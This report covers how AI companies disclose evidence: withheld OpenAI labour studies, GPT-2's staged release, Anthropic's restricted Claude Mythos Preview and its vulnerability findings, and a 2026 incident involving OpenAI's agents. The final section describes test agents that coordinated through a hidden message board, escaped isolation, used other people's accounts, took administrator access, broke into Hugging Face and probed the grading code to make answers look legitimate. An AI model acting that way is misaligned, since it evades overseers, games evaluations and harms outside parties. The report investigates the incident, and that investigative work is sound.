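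Outside economists need OpenAI's cooperation to study those records. In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) invited them to propose projects, including work on which occupations AI is displacing. It offered each project $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for an assistant, and access to usage data under a non-disclosure agreement. The researchers control the design and analysis, but before publication their work must pass an OpenAI review for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". An outsider would find it harder to judge an objection about context than one about privacy, because almost any unwelcome result could be said to lack context. The invitation also sets no deadline for the review.

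### Anthropic's research on jobs

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been much more alarming in public. In May 2025 he said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a July essay in which Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, reported no significant effect on the American labour market. Unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. The headline is premature, since Amodei's five years run until 2030, but Anthropic did let McCrory contradict its chief executive in public.

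Anthropic has also published less comforting research. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that junior technical jobs made up a smaller share of the company's open positions. By August, its interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models the American economy in 2030. In its scenarios, unemployment stays within its historical range even if AI doubles the normal rate of growth, but knowledge workers' wages and job prospects worsen in the fastest ones. According to Anthropic's *Economics*, the company's economists also fund outside research and track how people use Claude through a regular Economic Index.

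eWeek contrasts Anthropic's openness with OpenAI's caution, but the contrast rests on Amodei's warnings, and a chief executive can be outspoken while the company shelves studies. It is also harder to guess which results Anthropic would want to hide. Like any seller, it might worry that bad news about jobs would put off customers. But evidence that AI replaces skilled workers also advertises how capable Claude is, and David Sacks, then a White House adviser, accused the company of spreading fear in order to shape regulation. On that view, reassuring results would be the unwelcome ones.

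### How withheld studies change the evidence

A list of OpenAI's or Anthropic's publications leaves out the studies that the company began but never released. A hypothetical example shows how much difference that can make.

Suppose that a study finds harm to jobs with probability 0.7 if the harm is real, and with probability 0.3 if it is not. Each finding of harm then multiplies the odds that the harm is real by 7/3, and each finding of no harm divides them by 7/3. A company runs ten independent studies, and seven find harm while three do not. Together they multiply the odds by

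(7/3)⁷ × (3/7)³ = (7/3)⁴ ≈ 30.

A reader who began at even odds would now be about 97% sure that the harm is real. But if the company withholds four of the seven findings of harm, readers see three studies on each side. These cancel out, so readers stay at 50%, even though every published study is sound.

A reader who knows that the company ran ten studies can correct for the gap. If the company withholds only findings of harm, the four missing studies must all have found harm, and the odds return to 30 to 1. The reader doesn't even need to know how often the company withholds such findings. If the company is four times as likely to withhold a finding of harm as a finding of no harm, each missing study multiplies the odds by

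(4 × 0.7 + 0.3) / (4 × 0.3 + 0.7) ≈ 1.63,

and the four together by about 7. If the company drops studies for reasons unrelated to their results, the missing ones reveal nothing and the odds stay even. The correction therefore requires some idea of what the company would like to hide, which is easier to guess for OpenAI than for Anthropic.

A reader who does not know how many studies the company ran cannot correct for findings it withheld. The odds that AI is harmful would be 1 to 1 if the company withheld no findings of harm, and nearly 900 to 1 if it withheld eight. General distrust does not solve the problem, because a reader who assumes that four findings of harm are missing, when the company published everything, will be far too confident that AI is harmful. An honest company should therefore want outsiders to know how many studies it ran.

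### Registering studies in advance

Medical researchers register clinical trials before the results exist, so the total number of trials is known. The US government opened a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. From 2005, the editors of leading medical journals refused to publish a new trial unless its organisers had registered it before enrolling the first patient.

Research on antidepressants shows how useful a complete list of studies can be. Drug companies had to tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about the trials they ran to get a drug approved. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared those trials with what appeared in journals. The FDA had judged 38 of 74 trials positive, and journals published all but one of those. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were written up as if they were positive. A doctor who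 read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA had judged only 51% positive.

Registering a study doesn't force anyone to publish its results. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that only 41% of trials legally required to report results did so on time. They could calculate that figure only because the register also listed the trials that missed the deadline.

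An AI company could register the question, data, method and main outcome of each economic study before starting it. Otherwise, an economist could test employment, wages, hours and vacancies and report whichever looked best. Registration works less well for a company's own usage data, because its economists may have already looked at the data. OpenAI could start with the outside projects it funds, since its terms already list settling the design as a milestone before data access, and it could publish each design when it is settled. OpenAI has named the first 14 researchers and teams, so outsiders will at least be able to count how many publish.

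### Selective sharing and the tobacco industry

True results can mislead people even when every study is public. From the 1950s, American tobacco companies paid for research and publicised studies, including some by independent scientists, that cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2020) built computer models of these tactics in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*.

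In the models, scientists compare a familiar option, which works half the time, with a new one that is slightly better. They test the new option, share their results and revise their beliefs according to the rules of probability. Policymakers run no tests, and learn from a few of the scientists and from a propagandist. The propagandist shares real results, but only those in which the new option happened to do badly. The scientists can agree that the new option is better while the policymakers become confident that it is worse. Adding more scientists can make this worse, because the propagandist has more chance results to choose from.

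In another version, the propagandist runs studies and releases only the convenient ones, which is closer to what OpenAI's critics allege. Small studies work best for this. Suppose the new option works 60% of the time and the propagandist can afford 1,000 tests. If the tests are split into ten studies of 100, the new option has only about a 2% chance of succeeding fewer than 50 times in each study, so usually none of the studies will be misleading. If they are split into 100 studies of ten, it has a 17% chance of succeeding fewer than five times in each, so about 17 studies would wrongly favour the familiar option.

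Registration would expose the withheld studies in the second version, but it would not stop a company from promoting a one-sided selection of other people's published work. Officials can counter this by consulting reviews of the whole literature, or many scientists instead of a few. The policymakers in the models take the propagandist's evidence at face value, whereas real officials usually know who paid for a study. They can discount a company's research, though they may then ignore sound findings that only the company had the data to produce.

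### Telling weak work from unwelcome work

Companies can have good reasons not to publish a study. An OpenAI economist might find, for example, that employment fell in occupations where people use ChatGPT heavily. If higher interest rates hurt the same occupations, publishing the finding as evidence about AI would mislead people, and newspapers would give it more attention than a later correction. In his introduction to the April report, Chatterji warns against both overstating immediate disruption and understating the long-run effects. A researcher whose paper the company rejects for poor methods may also sincerely believe that the company objected to the findings.

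If the company refuses papers because of their quality, it should refuse weak studies with reassuring results about as often as weak studies with alarming ones. Outside economists could test this by grading the manuscripts with the results blacked out. Suppose a company refused eight of 20 alarming papers and two of 20 reassuring ones. Ten papers picked at random from the 40 would include eight or more alarming ones only about 3% of the time. If the graders also rated the two groups equally good, quality would be a poor explanation for the difference. However, OpenAI's team is small and could take years to produce 40 papers.

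Records of when a company objected to a study, and why, would be informative sooner. A company that approves a design and objects to the method only after seeing the results should explain why it didn't object earlier. Its later conduct is also evidence of whether the objection is sincere. A company that considers a study premature can let the economists collect more data and try again, or give the data to someone else, and it should be reluctant to use the study for its own planning. If executives use a forecast of job losses to decide whom to hire or what to sell, they can't easily argue that it is too weak to publish.

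## Staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

A company can also announce that it has built a dangerous model and restrict access to it. In a staged release, a few people get access first and others later, so that defenders have time to prepare. OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 this way in 2019, and Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 because of its hacking ability. Some models never leave the company that built them, but a staged release lets at least some outsiders check the company's claims.

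### The four releases of GPT-2

GPT-2 could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. OpenAI built it in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, when it announced GPT-2 in February 2019, followed by versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August. It released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November, the day The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

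Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI feared people might use the larger GPT-2 models to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. Larger models wrote more reliably, so OpenAI wanted to see what people did with each version before releasing the next. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the delay as an attempt to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

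Four research groups got early access to GPT-2, either under a non-commercial legal agreement or through a secure interface. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well statistical methods could detect the model's text. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the text's credibility out of 10. According to OpenAI, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

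OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI estimated that a detector in regular use would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. Suppose a website checks a million articles, of which 1% are machine-written. A detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds would flag 9,500 machine-written articles and 49,500 human-written ones. With 99.9% accuracy, it would flag 9,990 machine-written articles and 990 human-written ones. OpenAI published its detector anyway to help researchers, although this also made evasion easier.

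By November, OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse". Its staff had monitored public forums and seen some people discuss using GPT-2 for spam or phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords), but no sign that anyone was writing the code to do it. The discussions had declined by May, and Solaiman and colleagues attributed them to publicity around the first announcement. On that account, the warning drew some attention to the danger, which fits Bostrom's work on information hazards. The monitoring could reveal little about governments or skilled criminals, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

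### What the nine months bought

The delay may have prevented visible misuse, or GPT-2 may not have been very dangerous. The second explanation is more likely, because anyone could use the 774-million-parameter version from August, and participants in Cornell's study found its text almost as credible as the full model's. If propagandists had been waiting for a good enough model, some of their output should have appeared that autumn.

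OpenAI also could not stop others from building similar models. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it was possible. The chip company NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as large as the one OpenAI was withholding.

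The delay worked for a while because the company Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI also held back large models. But OpenAI had already described its method, and Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy could no longer keep the model from a motivated group. By November, other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI kept to its schedule mainly to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

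The nine-month delay therefore produced some useful research and a template contract for sharing unreleased systems, but probably little protection. Its drawbacks were also modest, since outsiders could study the smaller versions in the meantime. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that substantial research on a system's social effects can take months or even years, so nine months was not excessive if the purpose was research.

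### Publication norms and the GPT-4 report

OpenAI had discussed the release of GPT-2 with Partnership on AI, which then ran a project on responsible publication. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) recommended that researchers discuss possible harms in their papers, and that research leaders look for such harms early in a project and commend staff who identify them. It also recommended that conferences and journals consider the harms in peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers. The recommendations were voluntary, and they dealt more with careless publication of dangerous work than with companies that publish too little and give safety as the reason.

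That problem became more pressing in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Its technical report left out the model's size, training data, training method, hardware and computing power. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time.

OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 but withheld the method, which it had described for GPT-2 while withholding the model. Customers could test how GPT-4 behaved, and OpenAI published a long account of its dangers with contributions from more than 50 outside experts. But replication had been the only check that did not depend on OpenAI's permission. The students in Munich and at Brown had replicated GPT-2, and nobody could do the same for GPT-4 from OpenAI's report.

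### Who could use Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that the company did not plan to make it generally available. Instead, eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use it to find flaws in important software before attackers did. More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

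The announcement gave examples of flaws the model had found, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers had already fixed both.

For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. A match proves that the company had the finding when it published the hash and has not changed it since, but not that the flaw is serious. Hashes are an easy way to commit to a finding without revealing it, and an AI company could also use them for unpublished studies of jobs.

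At first, partners had to keep their findings inside the programme (Quartz, 2026, citing Reuters). Anthropic said the partners had asked for confidentiality because they feared attackers would target them (The Star, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, 2026). In mid-May, Anthropic changed the terms to let partners share findings, tools and code with regulators, other companies, the press or the public, provided they followed the usual rules for disclosing flaws responsibly.

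For about five weeks, a bank outside the programme might not have heard about a flaw that a bank inside it had found in software they both used. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* points out that smaller banks depended on partners such as JPMorganChase for this information. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, objected that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others". The partners' fear of attack was a good reason to let them hide their own involvement and unpatched flaws, but not to restrict warnings about software that other people also used.

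On 2 June 2026, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), said that a general release would need safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic may have finished the work in that week, or it may have released the model with weaker safeguards than it had described. Either way, defenders who relied on the 2 June statement had seven days to prepare for the release.

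Anthropic kept a sister model, Mythos 5, for vetted partners. The US government soon ordered the company to suspend access to both models under export controls. The government later let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations, according to announcements collected on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. The company no longer had sole control over who could use its model.

### Tests by outsiders

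The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos Preview in April. Some of the tests were security puzzles in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. A harder test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

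With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds three times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May a newer version completed the same simulation in six of ten attempts and a second, previously unsolved one in three of ten.

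In June, the research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The paper separates two abilities that an attacker needs and that people often confused in the public debate: discovering a flaw in software, and writing an exploit, which is code that uses a known flaw to break in.

Epoch combined about fifteen tests into one index of how well models write exploits. On this index, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. The intervals overlap, so the size of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is less certain than the size of its lead over the trend.

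Some critics had argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, and Epoch found some basis for this. Several published scores came from an early version of the model, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the much stronger version that Anthropic gave to partners in April. Some of the tests were also too easy to show a difference between the two models. Because the model was not public, sceptics could not rerun the comparison on the stronger version themselves and had to wait for someone with access to do it.

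Epoch was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at discovering flaws. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had just handed out up to $100 million in credits, and an older model might also have found many more flaws if people had spent that much on it. The start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used as examples. But recognising a flaw in a given piece of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines.

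Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was a hard test because its code had been heavily audited and its maintainers had already run several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview reported five flaws, but only one proved to be a real vulnerability, and its severity was low. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found problems better than earlier tools. Overall, Epoch thought that Mythos Preview and earlier models were all very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's practical advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws mattered.

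### How many flaws anyone fixed

Anthropic itself also scans open-source software and reports what it finds to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software. It publishes a running count, which covers Mythos Preview and other Claude models (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
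| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 629 |

The security company VulnCheck drew a harsh conclusion from the same data. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, about 0.6% of all findings. Maintainers had received another 4,866 findings that were not marked as fixed, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic's figures imply that maintainers had patched about 12% of the findings they had received.

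Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains most of the difference. VulnCheck counted entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public list, while Anthropic counts every flaw for which a maintainer has released a repair, even if the maintainer never replied. VulnCheck also divided by all 37,966 possible flaws, most of which nobody had yet checked or reported. The percentage of reported flaws that maintainers have patched is the better measure of how they are coping. The percentage of all findings patched better indicates how much potentially dangerous knowledge Anthropic is holding.

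The apparent trend also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck found only 15 additional fixes between early September and early November and concluded that repairs had stalled. Over roughly the same eight weeks, Anthropic's total of patched flaws rose from 421 to 629. Even at that rate of 208 repairs every eight weeks, maintainers would need more than three years to work through the 4,458 remaining reports, assuming no more arrived.

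Some of those reports are probably wrong. Anthropic advertises that 94.2% of findings are real, but this figure covers only the one-sixth that outside firms reviewed, and it includes flaws that somebody had already reported. Maintainers received 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly, without that review. Of the first 34 reports that curl's maintainers published from a later batch, they had rejected 19 and still had nine to assess, so at most 44% were real vulnerabilities. Curl is an unusually difficult case, but volunteers who receive unreviewed reports should not expect a rate near 94%.

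Claude also overestimated how serious the flaws were. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5% of the findings high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% of the same findings that way. This does not fit well with Epoch's impression that Mythos Preview was good at judging severity, although the list of findings mixes results from several Claude models.

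By November, VulnCheck had credited Anthropic with finding 442 officially catalogued flaws, and attackers had exploited only two of them. Garrity, who wrote the analysis, takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But attacks would also be rare if defenders found and repaired the flaws first, so it is impossible to tell from this number alone whether the programme worked or was unnecessary.

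The main limit of all these counts is that they cover only open-source software. In a progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, most of them in their own products. When Microsoft or Cisco quietly patches its own code, the repair does not appear in Anthropic's list. Companies can usually repair their own software faster than volunteers can, so outsiders are measuring the slowest part of the effort and must rely on the partners' own statements for the rest. Mozilla has provided the best public evidence of any partner. It fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

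Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, made an alarming video about Mythos days after the announcement. He later put the chance that its abilities had been overstated at "50/50" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* This is a reasonable position for someone without access. There is good evidence that Mythos writes better exploits, but the evidence that it is better at finding vulnerabilities is mixed, and the data that would settle the second question belong to Anthropic and its partners.

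### Time for defenders

Nine months passed between the first and last releases of GPT-2, but only nine weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the general release of Claude Fable 5. Those nine weeks are shorter than the 90 days software makers traditionally get to repair a single flaw. Fable 5's safeguards may have extended the protection that the delay provided, but only to the extent that they stopped attackers.

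The nine weeks in 2026 still probably did more good than the nine months in 2019. Under Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, this is because a delay helps if defenders can do something effective with it. A serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. In 2019 defenders had no way to make newspaper readers recognise machine-written text, and the detectors were not accurate enough to do it for them.

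Many defenders did not get the full nine weeks, because they had not yet been told about the flaws in their software. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious open-source flaws, of which maintainers had patched 75. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) still described human checking as the bottleneck in October. Maintainers were told late mostly because there were too few people to check the findings, and restricting the model for longer would not have removed the delay unless Anthropic also paid for more checking.

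A finding can lose its value or become more dangerous while it goes unreported. By September, Garrity had found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In one case, according to VulnCheck, AISLE had found a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. If other researchers are finding the same flaws independently, attackers may be too.

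Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months of June 2026, which is similar to Epoch's estimate of a seven-month lead over the trend. Unlike OpenAI in 2019, Anthropic had not published a method that students could copy, so the length of the delay depended more on a few large competitors. It also depended on the model's file staying secret. When Stability AI tried a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, somebody leaked the model after 12 days.

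### Checks on the company and the people left out

More people could check OpenAI's claims about GPT-2 than Anthropic's about Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic had many more partners. Anyone could download the smaller versions of GPT-2 in 2019, and several groups built their own copies of the largest version. The AI Security Institute ran the most independent test of Mythos Preview. Most other reports came from organisations that Anthropic had selected, which had received credits and wanted to keep their access.

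Testers may fear losing early access if they publish unflattering results, or readers may suspect that they do, which also damages the evidence. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* had already proposed a way to address this problem by having a neutral board decide who gets access during a staged release. Anthropic wrote in April that an independent body might eventually be the best place for work like Glasswing, but it chose the first partners itself.

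Researchers whom OpenAI left out in 2019 lost little, since they could work with a slightly weaker model. In 2026 a small bank or hospital outside the programme was worse off, because its attackers might soon have a tool that it had never been able to use. It could still use public models, which could already find many flaws. Business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7 in three weeks.

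Open-source maintainers received the findings whether or not they had the model, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Since October, Anthropic has let projects request scans for free, which gives them more control but also leaves more of the checking to them. According to Cornelißen, curl now requires anyone who finds a flaw of low or medium severity to report it in public. Curl made this change in response to the large number of reports it was receiving from many sources, including Anthropic's programme, which was meant to keep flaws secret until they were repaired.

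### Whether the restriction was marketing

Calling a model too dangerous to release also implies that it is very good. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who complained that Anthropic was boasting of a powerful model that "you can't evaluate yourself", without making clear the test conditions or how much people had helped. Garrity wondered whether Glasswing was "more of an overhyped marketing campaign". Anthropic clearly stood to benefit commercially, because large companies learned to rely on the model using free credits and would then pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output.

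On the day of the announcement, Willison (2026), an independent software developer, thought the restriction sounded necessary. Later evidence partly supports this view. The AI Security Institute, which had no product to sell, confirmed a real advance. Epoch concluded that the abilities were not just hype and that, if widely available, they would force everyone to patch software much faster. Anthropic also gave up nine weeks of general sales, though this was a smaller sacrifice if it lacked the computing power to serve everyone, and the credits cost it less than their face value.

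A restriction can be good publicity and still be justified, so Anthropic's motives are weak evidence of whether this one was. VulnCheck has a commercial interest too, since it sells data about vulnerabilities. It is more useful to ask which of Anthropic's claims an outsider could have disproved. An outsider with access could have disproved the claim about exploits, but the tests supported it. Nobody has properly tested the claim about discovering flaws.

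Anthropic could test without much difficulty whether the surge in discoveries came mostly from spending or from a better model. It could let an independent group run Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on the same programs with the same budget, and have reviewers who did not know which model had produced each report decide which flaws were real. If the two models found similar numbers of real flaws, most of the surge came from spending. Defenders without access to Mythos Preview then had less to fear from being left out, because they could have started checking their own code in April with Opus 4.6, which was already on sale.

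## What became known, and when, about the OpenAI and Hugging Face break-in

Anthropic chose when to tell the public what Claude Mythos Preview could do. OpenAI had less control over the timing of disclosure in July 2026, when AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the break-in four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

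The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated environment to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Three investigators from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research estimate that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. ExploitGym's creators think that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to attack in the way the test requires, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

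### Dates and lags

Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. Willison noted that the report mostly repeated OpenAI's 5 August talk at Black Hat, a security conference, so the public may have heard some of the facts marked "at the latest" three weeks earlier. Each lag is counted from the first date in its row.

| What happened | When the public learned of it |
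|---|---|
| 12 May: an agent in training leaves the first message for other agents | 5 August, at Black Hat (85 days) |
| About 26 May: OpenAI staff see an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | 26 August at the latest (about 92 days) |
| 27 June: a security alarm leads staff to the message board, and they let the test continue | 26 August at the latest (60 days) |
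| 4 July: the agents' activity causes an outage, and the next day staff find that agents had gained administrator access | 26 August at the latest (53 days) |
| 8 July: agents reach the internet again, a day after OpenAI restarts its tests | 21 July, without the date (13 days) |
| 8–13 July: about 1,200 agents exchange messages, and about 700 of them join the attack | 26 August, from METR and Redwood Research (49 days) |
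| 9–13 July: agents use other people's accounts on outside services | 28 July, in an update from OpenAI (19 days) |
| 11–13 July: agents break into Hugging Face | 16 July, from Hugging Face, which did not know whose agents they were (5 days); 21 July, from OpenAI (10 days) |
| 19 July: agents gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters | 5 August, at Black Hat (17 days) |
| 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in | 21 July (1 day) |

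The ten-day lag for the break-in has two parts:

10 days = 9 days until OpenAI found out + 1 day until it told the public.

OpenAI therefore admitted responsibility promptly once it knew. Staff investigated the alarm of 27 June at once, but the public did not learn of it for up to 60 days. Nobody expects a company to publish every internal alarm, so it is fairer to count from 20 July, when OpenAI could see what the alarm had meant. From that date, OpenAI took one day to admit responsibility and up to 37 days to disclose that it had missed warnings.

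OpenAI staff received fairly specific warnings. On 27 June, responders traced an alarm to an ExploitGym run whose agents were passing messages through a shared software library, and the staff on call advised them that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over the library. They rebuilt it and let the tests resume two days later. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or its significance, although another team at OpenAI had seen agents using it in late May. OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

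California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, arguing that its lack of safeguards led to the break-in, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) quotes the accusation that OpenAI also lacked the necessary monitoring. The missed alarms are relevant to that charge, and a court may be able to make OpenAI hand over records that no outsider has seen.

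By November, it was also public that on 19 July five agents, building on other agents' work, had changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* quoted an OpenAI account of that day that month.

### How OpenAI's account changed

In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and described the other model as "an even more capable pre-release model". The Record pointed out that the company had not said what data the agents accessed, how long they had access, or which software was vulnerable. OpenAI named the software a week later.

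By 24 July, AI executives were demanding more information. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions the day before, and that the company promised a technical report but gave no date. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive also wanted the details released. At the end of July, Hugging Face published a 23-page analysis with OpenAI's help. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's update that week had seven bullet points.

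The update corrected the description of the unreleased model. It was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release, so customers had less reason to fear that they would soon receive it. But according to the August report, the agents that took over OpenAI's cluster on 19 July ran on a different internal model, from the same family as Astra, the company's next product.

OpenAI's explanation of the motive changed too. It first said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up their main message board. Most then wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, to make their answers look legitimate. An AI classifier labelled learning about the scorer as the main motive for about 60 of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and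 getting solutions or other agents' records as the main motive for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, but OpenAI also said in its August summary that most agents already had the right answer. It added that its version of the scorer never made the check that the agents were trying to get around.

The difference matters for safety testing. If agents are only trying to get the answers, a company can hide the answers better, but if they are trying to deceive whatever is grading them, the results of other tests are also in doubt.

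OpenAI's early statements also gave little idea of the scale. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts that figure with an earlier belief that there were "one or two agents". That probably confuses agents with models, since OpenAI had named two models, each of which can run many agents at once. Hugging Face's first announcement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), had already described thousands of actions across a "swarm" of temporary environments. Even so, nobody outside OpenAI could have known that hundreds of agents were cooperating.

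### METR and Redwood's investigation

METR sent two staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood Research sent its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and worked at its offices for six days over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June through 13 July because an agent first gained administrator access on the first date and the attack on Hugging Face ended on the second. This period suits a study of the break-in, but it excludes the signs in May and the takeover of OpenAI's cluster on 19 July. Almost all the data came from 7 July or later, and the investigators saw only one transcript (the record of an agent's actions and written reasoning) from before the rebuild of 6 July.

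The terms also limited the investigators to seven questions, mainly about what the agents did and why. They could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope too.

On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts and then another 200. The complete set of messages arrived late on the last day. In their draft of 1 August, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

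During the second visit, they tested how much their transcripts were missing. They picked 100 messages at random. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could match only three of those to an author in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The transcripts were also a skewed selection, because OpenAI had found them by searching for signs of known steps in the attack.

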